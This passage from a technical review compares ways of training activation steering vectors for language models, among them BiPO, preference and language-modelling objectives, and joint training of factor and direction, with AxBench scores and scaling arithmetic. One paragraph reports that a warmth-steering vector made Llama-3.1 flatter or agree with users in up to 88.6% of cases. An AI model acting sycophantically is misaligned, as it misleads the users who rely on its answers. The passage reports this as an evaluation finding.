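- Factor selection covered 0.4 to 10 for BiPO and 2 to 50 for the language-modelling objective.

Wu and colleagues say they chose special factors for BiPO to optimize its performance. They may therefore have tried larger factors and found that BiPO did worse, but they don't report such a test. If they ran one, the fixed factor is less likely to put BiPO at a disadvantage.

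The LoReFT results are better evidence that the loss matters as well. The AxBench paper trained LoReFT with the language-modelling objective before factor sampling existed, and it scored 0.701 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.777 on Gemma-2-9B. When Wu and colleagues trained LoReFT with BiPO, also at a fixed factor, it scored 0.077 and 0.075. LoReFT is more flexible than a steering vector, so it may cope better with a fixed factor. But because it did well at a fixed factor with the language-modelling objective, its low scores with BiPO suggest that BiPO's loss, or its fit with the learning rates in the search, is also part of the problem.

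BiPO probably scores low both because its loss levels off early, as the formulas show, and because the fixed factor may have made training more fragile. Training BiPO with sampled factors, and training the language-modelling objective with a fixed factor, using the same search for both, would show how much each cause contributes.

### Choosing among 32 BiPO vectors

BiPO has worked well in at least one large study with very different settings. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) needed a chatbot whose warmth they could adjust in small steps for a month-long trial with about 2,000 people, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They trained BiPO vectors to make Llama-3.1 more or less "relationship-seeking", which includes expressing emotions and showing interest in a bond with the user.

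| Setting | Wu and colleagues, BiPO on Gemma-2-2B | Kirk and colleagues, BiPO on Llama-3.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training pairs | 72 | 15,896 |
| Learning rate | 0.04 | 0.0005 |
| Batch size | 12 | 32 |
| Passes through the data | 12 | 10 |
| Training steps | 72 | About 5,000 |

They trained 32 vectors, at nine layers of the 70-billion-weight model and seven layers of the 8-billion-weight model, and compared them in two stages. In the first stage, which needed no judge, they applied each vector at strengths from −20 to 20 and measured how well the model still predicted text and how strongly it favored the relationship-seeking responses. The model was stable only between about −2 and 2, which is about twice the strengths BiPO trains at (−1 and 1).

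In the second stage, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o grade answers at nine strengths in this range for coherence and relationship-seeking, and rank pairs of answers. This produced 1.2 million scores, or about 37,500 per vector on average, compared with 420 grades per vector on AxBench. They judged each vector by how steeply relationship-seeking increased with strength and how much coherence fell. They discarded any vector that another one beat on both measures, then chose the remaining vector that scored best with the two measures weighted equally. The chosen vector was applied at layer 31 of the larger model.

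Each unit of strength of the chosen vector raised the relationship-seeking score by 2.39 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and coherence was about 0.2 points lower than that of two commercial models following prompts. In a separate test with 297 people, perceived coherence showed no significant linear change as strength increased. On most of twelve standard benchmarks, scores stayed within 2% to 5% of the unsteered model's at strengths from −1 to 1. The damage was greater at −1.5 and 1.5, so the main trial used only strengths from −1 to 1.

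Selecting a vector for effect and coherence doesn't catch every side effect. In a sycophancy test, the model flattered or agreed with users 36.9% of the time with the chosen vector at strength −1.5, and 88.6% of the time at 1.5. Some overlap between sycophancy and warmth is to be expected, but a vector that makes a model agree with false statements could still get a high coherence score.

This result counts against a general claim that BiPO fails on large models. It doesn't show that more data or a lower learning rate would fix BiPO on AxBench, because warmth is also much closer to a chatbot's usual output than casino terms in a list of noble houses are. Kirk and colleagues also report the best of 32 vectors after a resource-intensive search, while AxBench averages scores over hundreds of vectors trained with the same settings.

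### Losses that can't be compared

Kirk and colleagues could rank their vectors because they scored them all in the same way. Cheng and colleagues tried to choose their refusal vectors by validation loss, which takes much less compute than generating and grading text. This worked for the language-modelling objective but not for the preference objective. They had trained preference vectors with two values of φ, the factor that shrinks the scaling term in RePS, and changing φ changes the loss itself, so the losses weren't comparable.

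In the invented pair from the discussion of the losses, suppose the concept response averages −1.2 per token under some vector and the plain response averages −1.5. With φ = 0.02, the scaling term is 3.6, the margin is −2.82 and the loss is 2.88. With φ = 0.00001, the scaling term is 1, the margin is 0.3 and the loss is 0.55. The vector and the model's predictions are the same in both cases, so the lower loss doesn't show which value of φ trains better vectors.

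Cheng and colleagues therefore used the loss only to find the best vector for each value of φ. To choose between the two winners, they computed a match score, the share of tokens in the validation responses that the steered model would have picked as its first choice. This score puts both vectors on the same scale, but vectors score higher for reproducing the wording of particular responses. Like the training losses, it may not show that a model repeats itself when it writes freely. Using it also meant that the language-modelling and preference vectors were selected by different procedures.

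The best number of training passes differed between the objectives. All vectors trained for up to ten passes, and the best language-modelling vectors came from the eighth pass on Gemma-2-2B and the ninth on Llama-3.2-3B. The best preference vectors came from the first and second. The preference objective may have learned refusal faster or started to overfit earlier. The validation data came from only 64 prompts, so the difference may also be partly due to chance. Whatever the cause, fixing the number of passes at ten for both objectives would have put the preference vectors at a disadvantage.

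All four of the best vectors used a learning rate of 0.01. This was the lower of the two rates that Cheng and colleagues tried, and a quarter of the lowest rate that Wu and colleagues tried for steering vectors. The tasks differ, so 0.01 may not suit AxBench, but this result is another reason to doubt that trying two learning rates is enough to compare objectives.

### Variation without these objectives

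Untrained vectors also require a search over layers and token positions. Cheng and colleagues computed difference-in-means candidates at many layers and at each token between the end of the user's request and the start of the answer. They rejected candidates that changed the model's other predictions too much and chose among the rest by how well each caused and prevented refusals. The best candidate came from the last of these tokens on Gemma-2-2B, the fourth from last on Llama-3.2-3B and the eighth from last on Qwen3-8B. They then trained the other vectors at the layers chosen for the untrained ones, which may have put the trained vectors at a slight disadvantage.

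Steering methods that use neither a language-modelling nor a preference objective also often give unreliable results. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three such methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. Two of them, function vectors and task vectors, take a vector from the model's activations while it reads worked examples of a task. The third, DoLa, chooses each token by comparing the predictions of different layers, without adding a vector. Earlier studies had tried these methods on only a few models.

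The results varied substantially, and many models showed no improvement or got worse. Da Silva and colleagues attribute this to flawed assumptions behind the methods. Trained vectors are therefore not unusual in giving uneven results, and success on one or two models is weak evidence for any steering method. But differences between models explain only part of the problem, because the AxBench scores of 0.024 and 0.821 came from the same model, layer and objective.

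## Why learning rate and starting size matter

Part of the gap between 0.024 and 0.821 may exist because gradient descent can move a vector only so far in a few dozen steps. The rough estimate below shows how tight that limit can be. It is calculated from published settings and does not appear in any of the papers.

### How far training can move a vector

Wu and colleagues trained their language-modelling vector at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B for 36 steps, with a learning rate that started at 0.04 and fell linearly to zero. Adam rescales the gradient entry by entry, so one step at the starting rate changes each entry by at most about 0.04. If all 2,304 entries change by that much, the vector moves by 0.04 · √2304, or about 1.9. The falling learning rate roughly halves the average step, so the 36 steps can add at most about 35 to the vector's length.

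A vector reaches that maximum only if every entry moves the same way at every step. If the steps pointed in unrelated directions, they would add up to a length of about 7. The lengths of about 20 to 30 that Wu and colleagues found are near the maximum for a 36-step run. Their RePS vector on the same model trained for 216 steps and could have reached a length of about 208, so something else must have kept it short. Perhaps the loss rises once the push is too strong.

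To judge these lengths, we need to know the typical length of an activation. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found that activations at a given layer are all about equally long in seven models from four families, so it makes sense to speak of a typical length. Wu and colleagues roughly matched their pushes to this length. They multiplied vectors of length 20 to 30 by factors of 2 to 20, which implies a typical activation length somewhere between 40 and 600, with a middle value of about 275.

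If a typical activation has a length of about 275, a steering vector of length 25 adds a push only 9% as long at factor 1, but 91% as long at factor 10. At this learning rate, 36 steps can't lengthen the vector enough to reach 91% at factor 1.

Adam cancels the effect of the factor a on the size of the gradient, so each step moves the vector v equally far at any factor and moves the push a·v by a times that distance. If the factor stays fixed during training, then training at factor 10 with a learning rate of 0.04 is the same as training at factor 1 with a learning rate of 0.4 and a starting vector ten times as long. Failure at factor 1 may therefore be due to the learning rate. Both rates that Wu and colleagues tried for steering vectors are far below 0.4.

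By the same calculation, the push from their BiPO vector on Gemma-2-2B is at most about 70 after its 72 steps. This limit is one way the fixed factor could have lowered BiPO's scores.

The AxBench vectors trained at factor 1 probably also had a poor direction, since Bao and colleagues say that they usually still worked best at a strength of about 1 after training. This may be because training at factor 1 finds a direction that lowers the loss for small pushes. The later layers don't respond in proportion to the push, so the best direction for a push of 25 may be a poor one for a push of 250.

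### Scaling rules for the factor and the direction

Joint training requires two learning rates and two starting values. Bao and colleagues used a theory of very wide neural networks to work out how these four settings should depend on each other.

Call the push z, so that z = a·v. If a training step changes the factor by Δa and the direction by Δv, the push changes by

Δz = Δa·v + a·Δv + Δa·Δv

where a and v are the values before the step. The first part comes from changing only the factor, the second from changing only the direction, and the third from changing both. For example, let a rise from 10 to 11 while v goes from (1, 0, −1) to (1.1, 0, −1). The three parts are (1, 0, −1), (1, 0, 0) and (0.1, 0, 0). They add up to (2.1, 0, −1), which takes the push from (10, 0, −10) to (12.1, 0, −11).

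The theory describes training as the width n, the number of entries in an activation, grows towards infinity while the depth and the number of training steps stay fixed. It assumes that the entries of the model's own activations stay about the same size, and that Adam rescales every gradient so that its entries have about constant size. Bao and colleagues call training stable if the entries of z neither explode nor vanish as n grows. They call it efficient if, in addition, each of the three parts of Δz has entries of constant size, so that training keeps changing both the factor and the direction.

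To turn these conditions into equations, write each quantity's size as a power of n. Let the learning rates of the factor and the direction scale as n to the powers r_a and r_v, and let their starting values scale as n to the powers s_a and s_v. Multiplying two quantities adds their powers, and adding two quantities keeps the larger power. After some training, the factor is its starting value plus its updates, so its power is max(s_a, r_a). The power for the direction is max(s_v, r_v). A quantity of constant size has power 0, which gives four equations:

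- From Δa·v: r_a + max(s_v, r_v) = 0
- From a·Δv: r_v + max(s_a, r_a) = 0
- From Δa·Δv: r_a + r_v = 0
- From z itself: max(s_a, r_a) + max(s_v, r_v) = 0

The third equation gives r_a = −r_v. Putting this into the first gives max(s_v, r_v) = r_v, so s_v can be at most r_v. Similarly, putting it into the second shows that s_a can be at most r_a. The fourth equation then holds automatically.

The learning rates for the factor and the direction must therefore be reciprocal in scale. If the factor's rate grows as √n, the direction's rate must shrink as 1/√n. Neither starting value may be larger in scale than its learning rate.

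These rules leave r_v open. Bao and colleagues set it to −1/2 because the common Kaiming method of initializing a network draws random entries whose typical size is proportional to 1/√n. The direction's entries and learning rate are then of order n^(−1/2), and the factor and its learning rate are of order n^(1/2). Two constants remain to be chosen, the starting size of the direction and the starting size of the factor. The variance of the direction's random entries is its starting size divided by n, and the factor's first value is its starting size multiplied by √n. On Gemma-2-2B, √n is 48, so a starting size of 2 for the factor means training begins at factor 96. With a starting size of 1 for the direction, the vector begins with entries of about 0.02 and a length of about 1.

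According to the theory, a very wide model hardly learns if the factor stays at 1 while the direction's learning rate shrinks with 1/√n, because the part a·Δv shrinks at the same rate. But a factor of 1 satisfies the rules if the direction's learning rate stays constant as the width n grows. These two cases look the same at a single width, because a rate of 0.04 on Gemma-2-2B could be a constant or 1.92/√n.

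A factor that is too large causes the opposite problem. While tuning vectors with factor sampling on Qwen2.5-32B, Bao and colleagues drew factors from 60 to 600 and got overall scores of about 0.406 with the language-modelling objective and 0.555 with the preference objective. With factors from 20 to 200, their final scores were 0.798 and 0.947. They count this as support for the theory, but it is weak support, since anyone who expects very strong steering to damage a model would predict the same result.

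The derivation does not depend on which loss produces the gradient, so if the theory is right, vectors trained on the language-modelling and preference objectives should both be sensitive to these settings. Bao and colleagues also derived the same rules for clamping, which sets an activation's component along v to a fixed value instead of adding a·v. Clamping made no essential difference in their experiments, and they recommend addition because it is simpler and takes less computation.

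### Joint training

The resulting procedure is short:

1. Draw the direction's entries at random and set the factor to its starting value.
2. Run the model on some training responses with a·v added, and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradients on a and v, and let Adam rescale each.
4. Change a and v, each with its own learning rate.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then steer with the final a and v.

The gradient on the direction v is a·G, as in ordinary training, where a is the factor and G is the sum of the loss gradients over all steered tokens. The gradient on the factor is the dot product v·G. With v = (1, 0, −1) and G = (0.4, 0, −0.1), this gradient is 0.5, which is positive, so training lowers the factor.

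Bao and colleagues first tested how much the settings matter, using ten concepts on each of three models, with three random seeds. They steered layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and layer 32 of Qwen2.5-32B. They kept the direction's learning rate at 0.04 and trained for 6 passes in batches of 12, while varying the factor's learning rate and both starting sizes.

The vectors were highly sensitive to learning rate and starting size. They reached the best scores only when the factor's starting size was above 1 and its learning rate was above 0.04. A larger starting size for the direction didn't help full-sequence vectors, which also worked with a narrower range of factor learning rates than prompt-only vectors did.

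The scores in this experiment measured only how strongly the concept appeared. Bao and colleagues chose this measure because the training data show the concept but not how to balance it against the instruction. However, it doesn't penalize strong steering that ruins the rest of the answer, so it may favor large factors. For the full AxBench test, they chose settings by overall score, and the selected values were more moderate. The factor's starting size was 1 or 2 for every full-sequence vector, although the search went up to 8. Its learning rate was usually 0.1, the lowest value in the stated search range of 0.1 to 20.

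### Does the factor learn much?

At such low learning rates, the factor can hardly move. The table gives the largest possible change under the selected settings. The calculation assumes that every step moves the factor in the same direction by its full learning rate.

| Model and objective | Starting factor | Factor's learning rate | Steps | Largest possible change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
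| Gemma-2-2B, language modelling | 96 | 1.0 | 72 | 75% |
| Gemma-2-2B, preference | 96 | 0.1 | 144 | 15% |
| Gemma-2-9B, language modelling | 120 | 0.1 | 108 | 9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, preference | 120 | 0.1 | 144 | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, language modelling | 72 | 0.1 | 144 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, preference | 72 | 0.01 | 288 | 4% |

In five of the six cases, the factor ends within 20% of where it started. This fits Bao and colleagues' remark that the trained factors of full-sequence vectors varied little between concepts, except on Gemma-2-2B. So in practice, joint training of these vectors is close to training with a fixed factor of about 100.

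With these numbers, the condition that both the factor and the direction should learn also looks doubtful. In the first step on Gemma-2-2B with the language-modelling objective, changing the factor moves the push by a length of about 1, while changing the direction moves it by up to 96 · 1.9, or about 180. Nearly all the learning happens in the direction. This doesn't contradict the theory, which only describes how the two parts scale with width.

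The benefit of joint training may therefore come mainly from a well-chosen starting factor. When the factor is fixed, it effectively multiplies the learning rate under Adam, so starting at 96 has much the same effect as training at factor 1 with a learning rate of about 3.8. Repeating the AxBench test with the factor frozen at its starting value would show whether learning the factor helps.

### Results on AxBench

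The table compares full-sequence vectors trained jointly with vectors trained by factor sampling and then given the best-scoring strength.

| Objective and method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language modelling, sampled factors | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
| Language modelling, joint training | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |
| Preference, sampled factors | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
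| Preference, joint training | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |

Joint training lost only one of the six comparisons, by 0.006. The winning score of 0.892 came from Wu and colleagues, so Bao and colleagues repeated that experiment. The score depended on which five of the ten instructions they used to pick the strength. It ranged from 0.831 to 0.906, with an average of 0.877 over ten random splits. Joint training beats that average by 0.009. Both differences are much smaller than the variation between splits, so the result is best treated as a tie.

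The largest gain with the preference objective is 0.035, on Qwen2.5-32B. Scores for that model vary between concepts with a standard deviation of more than 0.3, so an average over 100 concepts has a standard error of more than 0.03. The gains of 0.073 and 0.121 with the language-modelling objective are harder to attribute to chance.

Some of the jointly trained vectors' advantage may come from avoiding a noisy choice of strength. On Qwen2.5-32B, they scored 0.919. The sampled-factor vectors trained on the language-modelling objective scored 0.798 with the usual split of the instructions, but 0.952 when all ten instructions were used both to choose the strength and to compute the score. The 0.952 is too high because choosing and scoring on the same instructions favours lucky answers, but the sampled-factor vectors may still be nearly as good as the jointly trained ones. Searching for the jointly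 trained vectors' best strength in the same way would make the comparison fairer.

The methods also differed in search budget and training length. The joint-training search on Gemma covered 192 combinations of settings at one layer, while Wu and colleagues tried 24 per layer. On both Gemma models, the language-modelling vectors got more steps with joint training than with factor sampling, and the preference vectors got fewer, which might explain why the language-modelling vectors gained more. But on Qwen2.5-32B the differences in steps were reversed, and the language-modelling vectors still gained more.

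### From infinite width to real models

The theory describes how settings should change as a model gets wider, but the experiments cover too small a range of widths to test this. Gemma-2-2B has a width of 2,304 and Qwen2.5-32B a width of 5,120, so √n rises only from 48 to 72, and the factor's learning rate should rise by half. Each value in the search was two to ten times the one before, which is too coarse to detect such a change. The selected rate for the language-modelling objective fell from 1.0 to 0.1, but this doesn't refute the theory, because the models differ in much besides width. A proper test would need models of one family at several widths and a finer search.

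Activation lengths also depend on much more than width. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) compared three kinds of model at five layers and found that activations in GPT-J and Pythia were 4.8 to 20.1 times as long as in Llama. Under the theory's assumption that entries keep a constant size, a model would have to be 400 times as wide to have activations 20 times as long. If Llama-2-7b-chat's activations are also short, that might partly explain BiPO's original success with that model at strength 1.

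Differences between layers can be just as large. In a Gemma model with 46 layers, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) measured average activation lengths of about 940 at layer 0, 3,300 at layer 12 and 19,400 at layer 31. A push of length 35 would be about 1% of a typical activation at layer 12 and 0.2% at layer 31. Activation length grows by about 8% per layer in Gemma-2-2B, in the range that *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) analyzed, and by about 33% per layer in Qwen3-8B-Base. Settings tuned at one layer of Gemma-2-2B may therefore suit neighboring layers, but on Qwen3-8B-Base they could be off by a factor of two within three layers.

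The theory also describes an activation by the typical size of its entries, but *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* notes that an activation's length is not spread evenly over its entries. Adam's first step changes every entry by roughly the same amount, so the change can be large relative to some entries and negligible relative to others.

For these reasons, the constants still have to be searched for once for each layer and model. Bao and colleagues estimate that joint training needs up to 768 more tuning runs than factor sampling. After that, joint training avoids testing 14 strengths for each new vector, so they estimate that it breaks even after 768/14, or about 55, vectors.

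That figure assumes that a tuning run takes as long as testing one strength, which seems too optimistic. Each run also has to train a vector for each of the three concepts in the development set. At the 1.5 minutes per vector that Bao and colleagues report for the language-modelling objective on Gemma-2-2B, the training alone would take about 58 hours. If testing 14 strengths takes five minutes per vector, the break-even point is closer to 700 vectors. Joint training may still save time for someone who needs hundreds of vectors at one layer, but for a handful, testing several strengths is probably faster.

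Measuring the activations first might shorten the search for a good starting factor. One could run the model on a few prompts, record the typical activation length at the chosen layer, and set the factor so that the first pushes are a fixed fraction of that length. Wu and colleagues used this kind of matching for their sampled factors, and this approach would use it with joint training. The best fraction would still need tuning, but it might carry over between layers and models better than a multiple of √n does.
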